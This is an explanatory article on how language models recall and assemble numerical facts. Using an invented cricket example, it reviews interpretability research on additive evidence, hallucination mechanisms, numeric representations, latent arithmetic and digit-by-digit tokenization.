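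Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a toy problem, deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and 1.5 points are always subtracted. The numbers 4 and 9 each score −0.5, while 12 scores 0.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit can recognise them by itself. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to learn this arrangement because several simple circuits side by side are easier to learn than one long chain of steps.

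### A worked example with four candidates

The same arithmetic can produce a number that isn't the answer to any question. Suppose three sources of evidence affect the scores of four candidate answers to the question about Hale's first-class wickets. These scores are also invented.

| Source of evidence | 87 | 124 | 129 | 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale's own records | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Typical county tallies | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
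| Expectation of three digits | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Logit (sum) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Hale's own records most strongly support 87, which is correct. Typical county tallies most strongly support Cole's 124, with 129 third. The expectation of three digits doesn't distinguish between 124, 129 and 139. Overall, 129 still ranks first by a wide margin because it is the only candidate with substantial support from both Hale's records and the county tallies.

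The 1.2 in the top row is based on the assumption that Hale's two totals lend some support to their sum, which would require the model to add them without writing out the addition. That support could be much weaker. The other two rows give 129 a score of 1.9, so anything above 0.4 from Hale's records would put 129 ahead of 87 and 124. With no support from his records, 129 would come last.

The calculation adds up the evidence for each candidate and never averages their values, so 129 is not a compromise between the other figures. The average of 87, 124 and 139 is about 117, which has no advantage here because nothing in the example supports it. The calculation also doesn't use the fact that 129 lies between 124 and 139. If the column headed 129 were headed 900 and held the same scores, the model would answer 900 with the same probability. Numerical closeness matters only if it affects the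 scores in the table. It may well do so, since models have shared representations of size through which evidence for one number could also raise the scores of its neighbours.

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying odds, so several modest hints can together produce a confident answer. Hale's records make 129 more likely than 124 by a factor of $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$. County tallies multiply that ratio by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, and the expectation of three digits leaves it unchanged. The product is about 2.2, which matches 0.44 divided by 0.20.

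The table also shows why it may be wrong to look for one source of the number. If a researcher removed the row for typical county tallies, 87 would win by 2.0 to 1.8, and if they removed the row for Hale's records instead, 124 would win. The answer is 129 only when both rows are present, so a researcher who removed just one of them could mistake that row for the sole cause.

### Larger models, and records that change over a career

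Chughtai and colleagues found the same three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b, but their roles were less distinct in Pythia-6.9b. One relation head in that model raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words "plays the sport of". An earlier head had apparently copied the athlete's sport to those words. When the researchers blocked the path from the name to the relation, the relation head raised the same sports for every athlete. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so a table with separate rows for the name and the relation probably oversimplifies how a modern chatbot works.

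Later researchers have largely accepted the additive account. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, present it as part of current understanding, but their own experiments tested a narrower question, whether probes could tell which of five relations a text expressed from the activations of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Probes that read the outputs of individual attention heads were right about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the probes could use only the part of those outputs that came from the first name in the text. So heads bring in a good deal of information about the relation from elsewhere in the text, as one would expect if relation heads exist, but this doesn't show that the contributions to an answer add up.

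In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested addition more directly in four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using facts that change with time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should continue with Juventus.

They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In one, the tokens of the name draw on the year, so that enrichment itself depends on the date. When the researchers took the vector at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with another year, the logit of the first year's answer rose and that of the second year's answer fell. The logits of answers for other years hardly changed. In the other route, the last position reads the year directly, and MLP layers in the upper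 part of the model turn it into a preference for the right answer. (The MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b had shown no such preference, but those prompts contained no date to act on.)

Niwa and colleagues tested whether the effects of the two routes add up by measuring how far the right answer's logit exceeded that of an answer from another year. They opened each route alone and then both together. In three models, the sum of the separate gains was within 5 percent of the joint gain, and in a DeepSeek model it was 7 percent lower. The two routes accounted for 69 to 90 percent of the year's whole effect. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 percent of the combined gain for questions about political and other offices, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about sports teams.

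A bowler's wicket total also changes every season. Suppose yearbooks printed Hale's running total as 58 after one summer, 74 after the next and 87 when he retired. Each figure is true for its date, and including a year in the question might lead the model to the right one. The fan's question doesn't mention a year, so 58 and 74 could compete with 87 as further partial facts. If the model answered 74, a checker could trace the mistake to an old yearbook. An answer of 129 would be harder to explain, because it doesn't match any season's total.

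However, the comparison with Hale is loose. Niwa and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what happens when the selection fails. They also always put the year before the name. If the year came after the name, a model could not use it when processing the name's tokens, so that route would be unavailable.

### When the sum favours a wrong answer

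When a model gives a wrong answer, the right fact may never have been added to the sum, or it may have been added but outweighed by another answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted errors into these two kinds. Using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, they examined what the MLP layers added at the last token of the name. If the right answer did not rank in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary at any layer, they called the error a failure of *enrichment*. If it did, but the model still answered wrongly, they called the error a failure of *extraction*, meaning that later attention heads did not pick the right fact out of those available.

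| Model | Share of questions answered correctly | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 27% | 67% | 33% |

Researchers tested the division between enrichment and extraction errors with a form of patching. They added random noise to the name's embedding and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. Then they restored individual outputs from the original run to see which ones brought the error back. Enrichment errors depended mainly on MLP layers low in the model, and tended to involve little-known subjects and produce nonsensical answers. Extraction errors depended mainly on attention heads higher up, and the subject was often more strongly linked to the wrong answer than to the right one.

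Both failures are possible with Hale. If the model failed to retrieve his records, the top row of the invented table would be close to zero and the model would answer with Cole's 124. The answer 129 better fits an extraction error, in which the model retrieves something about Hale, including 87, but other evidence outweighs it. The 1 percent test would be hard to apply to a wicket total, though, because 1 percent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens and there are only 200 plausible totals. If each total were one token and a layer raised all 200 at the name of any bowler, 87 could pass the test without any stored link to Hale.

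Extraction becomes harder when a rare fact resembles a common one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". In this kind of error, which they call *overshadowing*, the model answers as if the word that distinguishes the rare case were missing from the prompt.

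To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial statements in which a common pattern and a rare one shared most of their words. The training data contained no false statements that the models could have copied. The researchers counted how often a model gave the common answer to a rare prompt and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt, where it was right. This relative rate, $R$, grew with the logarithm of the popularity ratio $P$, the number of common statements for each rare one:

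$$R(P) = \alpha \log\!\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2 to 10 therefore increases $R$ as much as raising it from 10 to 50. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part. For example, if the question about Hale has 13 tokens and only the one token for his name would differ in a question about Cole, the relative length is 13.

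Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, among models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion weights. This doesn't mean that larger chatbots make more factual errors overall, because the models learned from small sets of artificial statements and $R$ measures only how one pattern displaces another. But the fitted curves also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8 percent.

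Pure overshadowing would give Hale someone else's number. If his row in the invented table is shrunk to a tenth of its size, 124 beats 129 by 2.12 to 2.02. The model would answer 129 only in a milder case, where the evidence about Hale is still strong enough to favor 129 over Cole's total but too weak to produce 87.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that also tests this account. They run the prompt again with the overshadowed word masked and subtract the resulting log-probabilities from the original ones. Masking Hale's name would leave the two lower rows of evidence, and subtracting those would leave only his own records, which favour 87. In practice the rows may not separate so neatly. On one of their two sets of overshadowed questions, the method raised Mistral-7B's share of exact answers from 21.6 to 49.5 percent.

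Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the fragments of a prompt that trigger a false answer, which need not be next to each other. In their example, a model had to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It produced singers who were not born there. Adding a sentence that said the man never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film and the word "never" did not stop the association.

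For a fragment $f$ and an output $o$, they define the association $\Psi$ as the logarithm of how much more often $o$ appears when $f$ is in the prompt. If the fragments occur independently of one another, the associations add:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_f \Psi(o, f)$$

Suppose 129 appears in 0.5 percent of a model's answers overall, and that "first-class wickets" makes it four times as likely, "Northshire" three times as likely and "Hale" twice as likely. The formula gives $0.5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ percent. But real fragments are rarely independent. "First-class wickets" and "Northshire" both point to county cricket, so this calculation probably counts some evidence twice.

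Sun and colleagues searched for the parts of a prompt that most reliably reproduced a false answer. They kept half of each prompt's tokens, replaced the rest in several ways, and checked whether the same error returned. When they kept the tokens their method chose, the error returned 46.5 percent of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 19.8 percent for the best competing method. In one case, GPT-4o was given a web link to a research paper and wrongly identified it as the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It gave the same title when parts of the link were placed among random characters or after a sentence about a cat.

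On numerical questions, one of the seven types tested, the error returned 87 percent of the time in the Llama model and 76 percent in Olmo-7B, the highest rates for either model. But the competing methods also scored between 51 and 64 percent on these questions, so wrong numbers may be easy to reproduce whichever half of the prompt remains. Similarly, if the model also answered 129 for other Northshire bowlers, the rest of the question would be a more likely trigger than Hale's name.

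### From names to numbers

Most of this evidence concerns names, not numbers. Chughtai and colleagues included no relation with a numerical answer, and they excluded facts whose answer began with a single-character token, which would rule out numbers written digit by digit. Yu and colleagues considered only answers that began with a capital letter. Agarwal used prompts whose answers were capitals, languages, word forms and chemical symbols, and Niwa and colleagues used prompts with answers such as teams and offices. The experiments on attention heads and routes also used models with no more than about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models have.

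The addition itself works the same way for numbers, because the logit of a number token is a sum, like the logit of "France".

The components themselves are much less certain to carry over. *Summing Up The Facts* doesn't show that any head raises wicket totals in general, or that a subject head can fetch 87 from Hale's name as it fetches "basketball" from Michael Jordan's. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined which heads promote a learned fact and which promote a contrary statement, and found that the heads that mattered changed with the category of the subject and of the answer. Some heads had an average effect close to zero over the whole dataset but a large effect on individual prompts. So a head that matters for countries may do nothing for wicket totals, and a head that researchers dismissed because of its small average effect might matter a great deal for Hale.

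Numbers also differ from countries in ways that could change what the model adds up. Because numbers have an order and a size, evidence for 124 might partly support 125, whereas evidence for France doesn't similarly support the next country in an alphabetical list. If a model writes 129 as three separate digits, it has no single logit for the whole number, so the evidence has to add up separately for each digit.

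## How a model estimates a size or adds figures without writing the sum

A model can represent the rough size of a wicket total before it writes any digits. It can also add two numbers in a single pass through its layers, without writing out the working. Either ability could contribute to Hale's 129.

### Directions for size

To look for a representation of size, researchers usually fit a linear probe. In its simplest form, it takes the vector $x$ at the last token of a name and calculates

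$$\hat{y} = x \cdot u + b$$

The researcher chooses the vector $u$ and the number $b$ so that, across many people, the estimate $\hat{y}$ comes as close as possible to a known figure, such as a birth year. The vector $u$ is a direction in activation space. Adding a positive multiple of it to $x$ raises the estimate, and subtracting one lowers it.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such directions in Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places and fitted a probe to the model's own answers, right or wrong. Using seven directions, the probe explained 91 percent of the variation in the birth years the model gave, but for elevation the best fit explained only 43 percent. Although the activation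 vectors had 5,120 dimensions, two to six directions held nearly all the information the probes could find.

Heinzerling and Inui then changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would change too. The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As they pushed the activations further along one of the birth-year directions, it answered 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. When they pushed the opposite way, it answered 1882 and then 1880.

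The answers moved in jumps, and many of the edits changed nothing. The jumps were much larger for populations. The model gave 40,000 for the town of Zittau, and the first edit to increase the answer changed it to 10 million. Further edits produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which probably appear in the training data as the populations of China and the world. A gradual change in the activations can therefore make the answer jump to another familiar number. If the same happens with wickets, an estimate above 100 might come out as a total common in cricket writing.

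The same directions affect comparisons. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. When they shifted the activations for the second person along a birth-year direction, the model changed its answer far more often than when they used a random direction. The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. For questions about which city had the higher latitude, the chosen direction did little better than a random one, but the model had answered only 56 percent of those questions correctly before the edits.

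### How one attribute disturbs another

Editing one property in a model's activations often changes its answers about another. When Heinzerling and Inui moved Llama 2 13B's activations along a birth-year direction, the average rank correlation between the edit and the model's answers was 0.84 for birth year and 0.68 for death year. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Some of the effect on death year is expected, because people born later tend to die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, unintended effects averaged 0.53 across all the properties, not far below the 0.65 average for intended ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use the same directions for large and small quantities of any kind.

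Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion. Their test set contained 402 people, each with a birth year, a death year and the year they started work, and 777 places, each with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They trained a probe on one attribute, using separate examples, and applied it to the activations from questions about another. For instance, they trained a probe on the years people started work and used it to predict when people were born.

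The career-start probe predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. Some correlations between area, population and latitude were also stronger in the probes' readings than in the real data. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models pick up real correlations between attributes and tend to exaggerate them.

One objection is that a probe can't easily separate two attributes that nearly always rise together. In about 8,000 entries from the public database Wikidata, birth year and career start had a rank correlation of 0.98. Takagi and colleagues therefore used *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities still go together after removing what each shares with a third:

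$$r(\hat{Y}, Y \mid Z) = \frac{r(\hat{Y},Y) - r(\hat{Y},Z)\,r(Y,Z)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(\hat{Y},Z)^2\right)\left(1 - r(Y,Z)^2\right)}}$$

Suppose a probe estimates bowlers' first-class wicket totals ($\hat{Y}$), and we want to know whether it tracks those totals ($Y$) or only their one-day totals ($Z$). The partial correlation shows, roughly, whether the estimate still rises with first-class wickets among bowlers who have the same number of one-day wickets. If the estimate correlates at 0.7 with first-class totals and 0.6 with one-day totals, and the two totals correlate at 0.8 with each other, the formula gives $(0.7 - 0.48)/0.48 \approx 0.46$. If the probe tracked only one-day totals, its estimate would correlate at $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ with first-class totals, and the partial correlation would be zero.

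In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year at its peak and below 0.2 with career start. The career-start probe also correlated more with birth year, at more than 0.4, than with career start, at less than 0.2. The 0.98 correlation between birth year and career start affects both probes, so it does not explain the difference alone. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode birth years more strongly because they are better known, and that the weaker memory of career starts is mixed up with them. Similarly, the area probe picked up more of population than the population probe picked up of area.

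In Hale's case, the model could mix up its weak memory of his first-class total with better-known facts, such as how long he played, and this could push the estimate above or below 87. This mixing would not by itself add 42 to 87, because two attributes can share a direction without the model summing their values. Several of a bowler's statistics also rise together, and the formula removes the influence of only one at a time.

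### The pull of numbers in the prompt

Numbers in the conversation can also shift an answer. Takagi and colleagues put several questions and answers about other people or places before the one they wanted answered. One prompt listed the areas of four towns, all between 120 and 135, before a question about the area of Sapporo. The examples were irrelevant, since knowing one town's area is almost no help in estimating another's.

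Researchers asked four models 1,000 questions about each of six attributes and calculated the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example numbers, controlling for the true answer. This correlation rose with the number of examples in all four models and was higher in the smaller models than in the larger ones.

The examples also changed the activations. With eight examples, the readings from a probe at the final question mark correlated with the examples' average. They correlated less strongly with the model's answers, and the gap between the two correlations was wider in larger models. So a large model's activations can shift towards the examples without its answer shifting as much.

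If a fan had just discussed Cole's 124 and Marsh's 139 with the chatbot, those numbers might shift its estimate of Hale's total towards their midpoint, 131.5. Asking about Hale in a new chat would avoid this effect, although the model might still recall the team-mates' records from its weights.

### A spread of totals

When a model estimates a size, a range of answers becomes likely. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) found that a probe could predict a number's order of magnitude with over 90 percent accuracy before the model had written any of it. Probes could also predict the mean and median of the numbers the model would give.

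Suppose the model's estimate for Hale is a bell curve centred on 115, with a standard deviation of 20. About 70 percent of its answers would then fall between 95 and 135, but only 1.6 percent would be exactly 129. The most probable answer, 115, would come up 2 percent of the time. An estimate like this could explain why the model doesn't output 12 or 900, but it doesn't explain why the model outputs 129 in particular.

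Repeating the question would help to test this. Suppose a hundred people ask it in new chats, and the chatbot samples its answers. If their totals are scattered from the 80s to the 150s, a broad estimate is a reasonable explanation. If most of them get 129, something else must make that number more likely, such as how often it appears in cricket writing, or the model adding the figures.

### Does the answer use what a probe finds?

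A probe may read a quantity that has little effect on the model's answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a probe identified the larger number 93 to 99 percent of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whichever was larger.

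Yuchi and colleagues then trained the models on the comparison task, which raised their average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. When they also trained the activations to make the probe more accurate, the average rose to 95 percent. This suggests that better representations help, but they acknowledge that they did not edit the activations directly to see whether the answers changed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, did make such edits, which had little effect in the layers that represented size most clearly. In Llama and Mistral models, the distances between the activations for different numbers depended more on the numbers' ratio than on their difference. With this spacing, 129 and 139 are about four times closer together than 29 and 39, so the model could more easily confuse two large totals. The spacing was clearest in the later layers, where pushing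 the activations along the direction for size changed the models' comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing them in random directions. In the early layers, where the spacing was weakest, it changed them 4.1 times as much. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and a straight-line push could miss effects that depend on a more complicated pattern of activations.

The edits to Karl Popper's birth year are stronger evidence than any probe reading because they changed the model's answer. However, these experiments covered well-known people and places, and the edits were made in layers about a third of the way through the model.

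### Addition by two paths at once

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to give the answer immediately. They found two parallel paths of features. One path works with rough sizes. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to another for a sum near 92. The other path works only with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

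Neither path has to calculate the whole answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit settles the answer if the rough path narrows it to the right ten. (When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying a one.)

The same features are active in text that never mentions addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

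The *Polymer* citation is especially relevant to Hale because only one of the two numbers was in the prompt, and the model had to supply the other, the journal's founding date, from its weights. But citations of the journal give the volume and year side by side, so the model could have learned how they are related from its training data. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are its successes.

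### Addition on circles

Other researchers describe the arithmetic in terms of circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gave an account of this kind for GPT-J and other models, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number $n$ by its position on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed period $T$. The angle on each circle is

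$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

and the main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. On that circle, 87 is seven-tenths of the way round and 42 is two-tenths. Adding the angles gives nine-tenths, which is the position of every number that ends in 9.

On the circle with period 100, the same addition gives 29 hundredths of a turn. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so 29, 129 and 229 have the same position on every circle. The model needs other information to choose between them, and a wrong choice would change the answer by at least 100.

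Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this rather than count round a circle of twelve, even though it represents months in such a circle. A group of 28 units in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's units, does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

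To test this, they copied part of the activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from a month question into a plain sum, the model tended to give the total, such as 14. It also became more likely to answer 114, perhaps because questions about months never need the hundreds digit.

The model answered some of the month questions incorrectly, such as the one about twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from those questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 for the October question) 63 percent of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. A model can therefore calculate a sum without giving it as the answer. In Hale's case, the model would have to give the sum as its answer without being asked for it.

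### From 87 and 42 to 129

The same mechanisms would handle Hale's totals easily. In Claude's method, the rough path would give a sum near 129, and the other would add 7 and 2 to get the last digit, 9. If the rough path were off by about ten, the model would answer 119 or 139.

The sum would be correct, but it would answer a different question, since the fan asked only about first-class matches.

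The main problem with this explanation is that the model would need to retrieve 87 before it could add 42. It would then already have the right answer and would have to replace it with a worse one.

This could still happen. Misfiring heads like those Chughtai and colleagues found could bring both of Hale's totals to the end of the question. If the training data often gave combined totals for other players, the model might also have learned to add the totals from the two formats in sentences about a bowler's career.

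The model could then give an intermediate sum as its answer. When Claude was given "(4 + 5) * 3", Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 plus 5 made it more likely to say "9" by default. Other features detected that the expression had another step, and Claude correctly answered 27. If the model added Hale's totals and nothing in the question counteracted the result, the logit of 129 would rise.

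### Silent recall in several steps

To reach 129 by addition, the model would also have to use facts from its weights in a further step without writing them down. Models can sometimes do this. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active in an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

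Learned associations between names make correct answers hard to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues consider questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find her birth year and then the host, or just link her name with the United States. To prevent this shortcut, they excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that even without such a link, it is unclear whether a model takes the steps separately or encodes the combined relation as a whole.

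Experiments with invented facts avoid much of this uncertainty because the researchers control what the model has seen. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught such facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could combine an invented fact with one that was already part of their general knowledge.

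In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, a closest friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97 percent of single-step questions, such as when someone was born. When asked for the birthday of a person's friend without being given the friend's name, they were right about 1 percent of the time.

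Karmim and colleagues then added training texts that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture of texts, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-step questions about those people. For people who never appeared in a combined text, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every condition. The models had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method. The largest model in their comparison of sizes had 774 million weights, so commercial chatbots may do better.

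Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the failure in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts written as symbols. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the fact needed for the second step had already been used as the second step of a training question. It failed if it had learned that fact only on its own, however long training continued.

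The lower layers found the intermediate item correctly in both cases. But for a fact learned on its own, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to output it and never learned to look up that fact from an intermediate item. A model that passed its activations through the same layers twice could combine all the facts.

Hale's totals differ from these cases in that the model can retrieve both directly from his name, without needing one to find the other. The difficulty is in adding them. A yearbook entry trains the model to produce "87" after a phrase about Hale's first-class record, but not to use 87 as an input to a sum. No text combines his two totals either, so he resembles the people for whom Karmim and colleagues' models failed.

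In the invented table of evidence, 129 came first only if its score from Hale's own records was above 0.4. These experiments do not show whether a large chatbot would provide even that much support for a little-known player. They also did not test whether a model can recall two obscure totals and add them, let alone whether it would do so when asked for only one.

We can check this against other bowlers' records. If Cole had taken 31 one-day wickets and Marsh 18, a model that regularly added the wickets from both formats would give Cole's first-class total as 155 and Marsh's as 157. One matching total could easily be a coincidence, but if the model gave sums like these for many players, addition would be a much better explanation of Hale's 129.

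## How a number is built from its digits

Some models have a single token for 129, as the examples so far have assumed. Others write 1, 2 and 9 as separate tokens and predict each digit in turn. A model of this kind could produce 129 by combining the 1 and 2 of Cole's 124 with the 9 of Marsh's 139. A model with a single token for 129 could make much the same mistake, because models seem to represent a number's digits separately even when the number is one token.

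### Two ways to split a number

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how a number is split. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit. OpenAI's latest open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) places GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this second group.

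These models still need several tokens for longer numbers. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers from the left, three digits at a time, so 1290 becomes "129" and "0", and 12904 becomes "129" and "04". After writing "129", the model can therefore still end up with 129, 1290 or 12904. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines models that split years in a similar way. Once such a model has written "202", only the years 2020 to 2029 remain possible.

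Splitting numbers from the left makes addition harder, because tokens in the same position can stand for different place values. In 1290 + 870, the first token of 1290 counts tens and the first token of 870 counts ones. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) put commas into long numbers to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group the digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Both models are now old, and Hale's totals are too short to have this problem.

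### From digits to 129

If each digit is a token, the probability of the whole number follows from the chain rule:

$$P(129) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(9 \mid 12)$$

The last factor is the probability that the model writes 9 after it has written 12, and all three factors also depend on the question. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) also multiplies by the probability that the model then stops, because otherwise the probability calculated for 12 would include 124, 129 and every other number that begins with 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the model always stops after three digits.

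Suppose the model can't retrieve Hale's record and instead repeats one of his team-mates' totals, 124 or 139, with equal probability. The first digit is always 1. The second is 2 half the time and 3 half the time. If the model has memorized each total as a whole, a 4 always follows the 2 and a 9 always follows the 3. Then $P(9 \mid 12)$ is zero, and so is the probability of 129, because an exact half-and-half mixture of two memorized numbers can only produce one of the two.

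To produce 129, the model has to lose the connection between the second digit and the third. If it chose them independently, the probability of 129 would be $1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. In between, the model might keep the two digits linked in a share $L$ of cases and choose them independently in the rest, which gives

$$P(129) = \frac{1-L}{4}$$

| | 124 | 129 | 134 | 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
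| Always linked ($L = 1$) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Usually linked ($L = 0.8$) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Independent ($L = 0$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We can also express the link in logits. When $L$ is 0.8, a model that has written 12 has a 0.9 probability of writing 4 next and a 0.1 probability of writing 9. The logit of 4 must then be higher than the logit of 9 by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the 2 produces a smaller difference, the model writes 129 more often.

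A model can write digits one at a time without mixing up numbers. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) describes the process as a tree in which each digit narrows the range left by the digits before it. The paper shows that, under some assumptions about the model, such a tree can approximate any smooth distribution of values more and more closely as the number of digits grows. A model that has learned both totals well can keep them apart, because its choice of the last digit can depend on the 2 it has just written. Splicing is more plausible if the model associates both 4 and 9 with Northshire's bowlers but has only weakly learned which digit follows which. How often this happens with real statistics is an open question.

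If the model splices the two totals, 134 should appear as often as 129. This holds even if the model is more likely to take a digit from Cole's total than from Marsh's, as long as that likelihood is the same for both digits. If a hundred people asked about Hale and twenty got 129 but none got 134, splicing would be a poor explanation. Adding 87 and 42 would be a better one, because it gives no reason to expect 134.

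### Committing to the first digit

A model that writes a number one digit at a time can miss the number to which it assigns the highest probability, because each digit limits which numbers it can still write. For example, suppose it gives 87 a probability of 0.30, 129 and 139 0.25 each, and 124 0.20. Three of the four numbers begin with 1, so the first digit is 1 with a probability of 0.70. Greedy decoding picks the most probable digit at each step, so it writes 1, then 2 (because 124 and 129 together are more probable than 139), then 9, which gives 129. With the same probabilities but one token per number, it would give 87.

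*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports an experiment on errors of this kind. The researchers began a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model write the rest. For answers of more than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model they tested on English benchmarks. Random, incorrect and generic openings did not help.

We could try the same with Hale by starting the answer with an 8, but this gives away much of the answer, because only 11 of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 begin with 8. We could conclude that the model had learned his total only if it wrote 7 next much more often for him than for other bowlers.

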